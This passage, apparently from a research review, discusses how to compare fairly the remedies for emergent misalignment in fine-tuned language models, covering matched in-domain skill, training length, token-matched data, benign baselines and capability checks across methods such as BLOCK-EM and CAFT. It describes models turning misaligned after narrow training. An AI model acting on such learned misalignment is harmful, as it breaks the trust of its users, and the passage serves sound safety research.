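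The models being compared should also match in in-domain performance, because a model that has learned less of a harmful task will often look safer. Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning schedules, and none avoided this problem. If a remedy leaves the model with only 80% of the narrow skill, the right baseline is an ordinary model whose training was stopped at 80%. BLOCK-EM partly makes this comparison by plotting each method at several strengths. Some comparisons should also use a harmless narrow skill, as in the French-language test of Riché and colleagues.

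Training length could also change the ranking. With BLOCK-EM, misalignment came back after two passes through the data, whereas longer training improved the trade-off for Azarbal and colleagues' KL penalty. Stopping after one pass therefore favours BLOCK-EM, so a test should run for several passes, with results reported along the way. Given Rao and colleagues' experience, added data should match in number of tokens as well as number of examples.

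The final measurement could combine long and short prompts, questions with cues from the training domain, and separate scores for several behaviours. It would also need a benign fine-tune for comparison and a check on general ability. In EMERGE, the model with the largest average shift also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been incompetence.

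The test should run under two sets of rules, one that lets the developer add good examples and one that doesn't. CAFT and BLOCK-EM could use the added examples too, but nobody has yet shown whether either does better than adding good examples alone.
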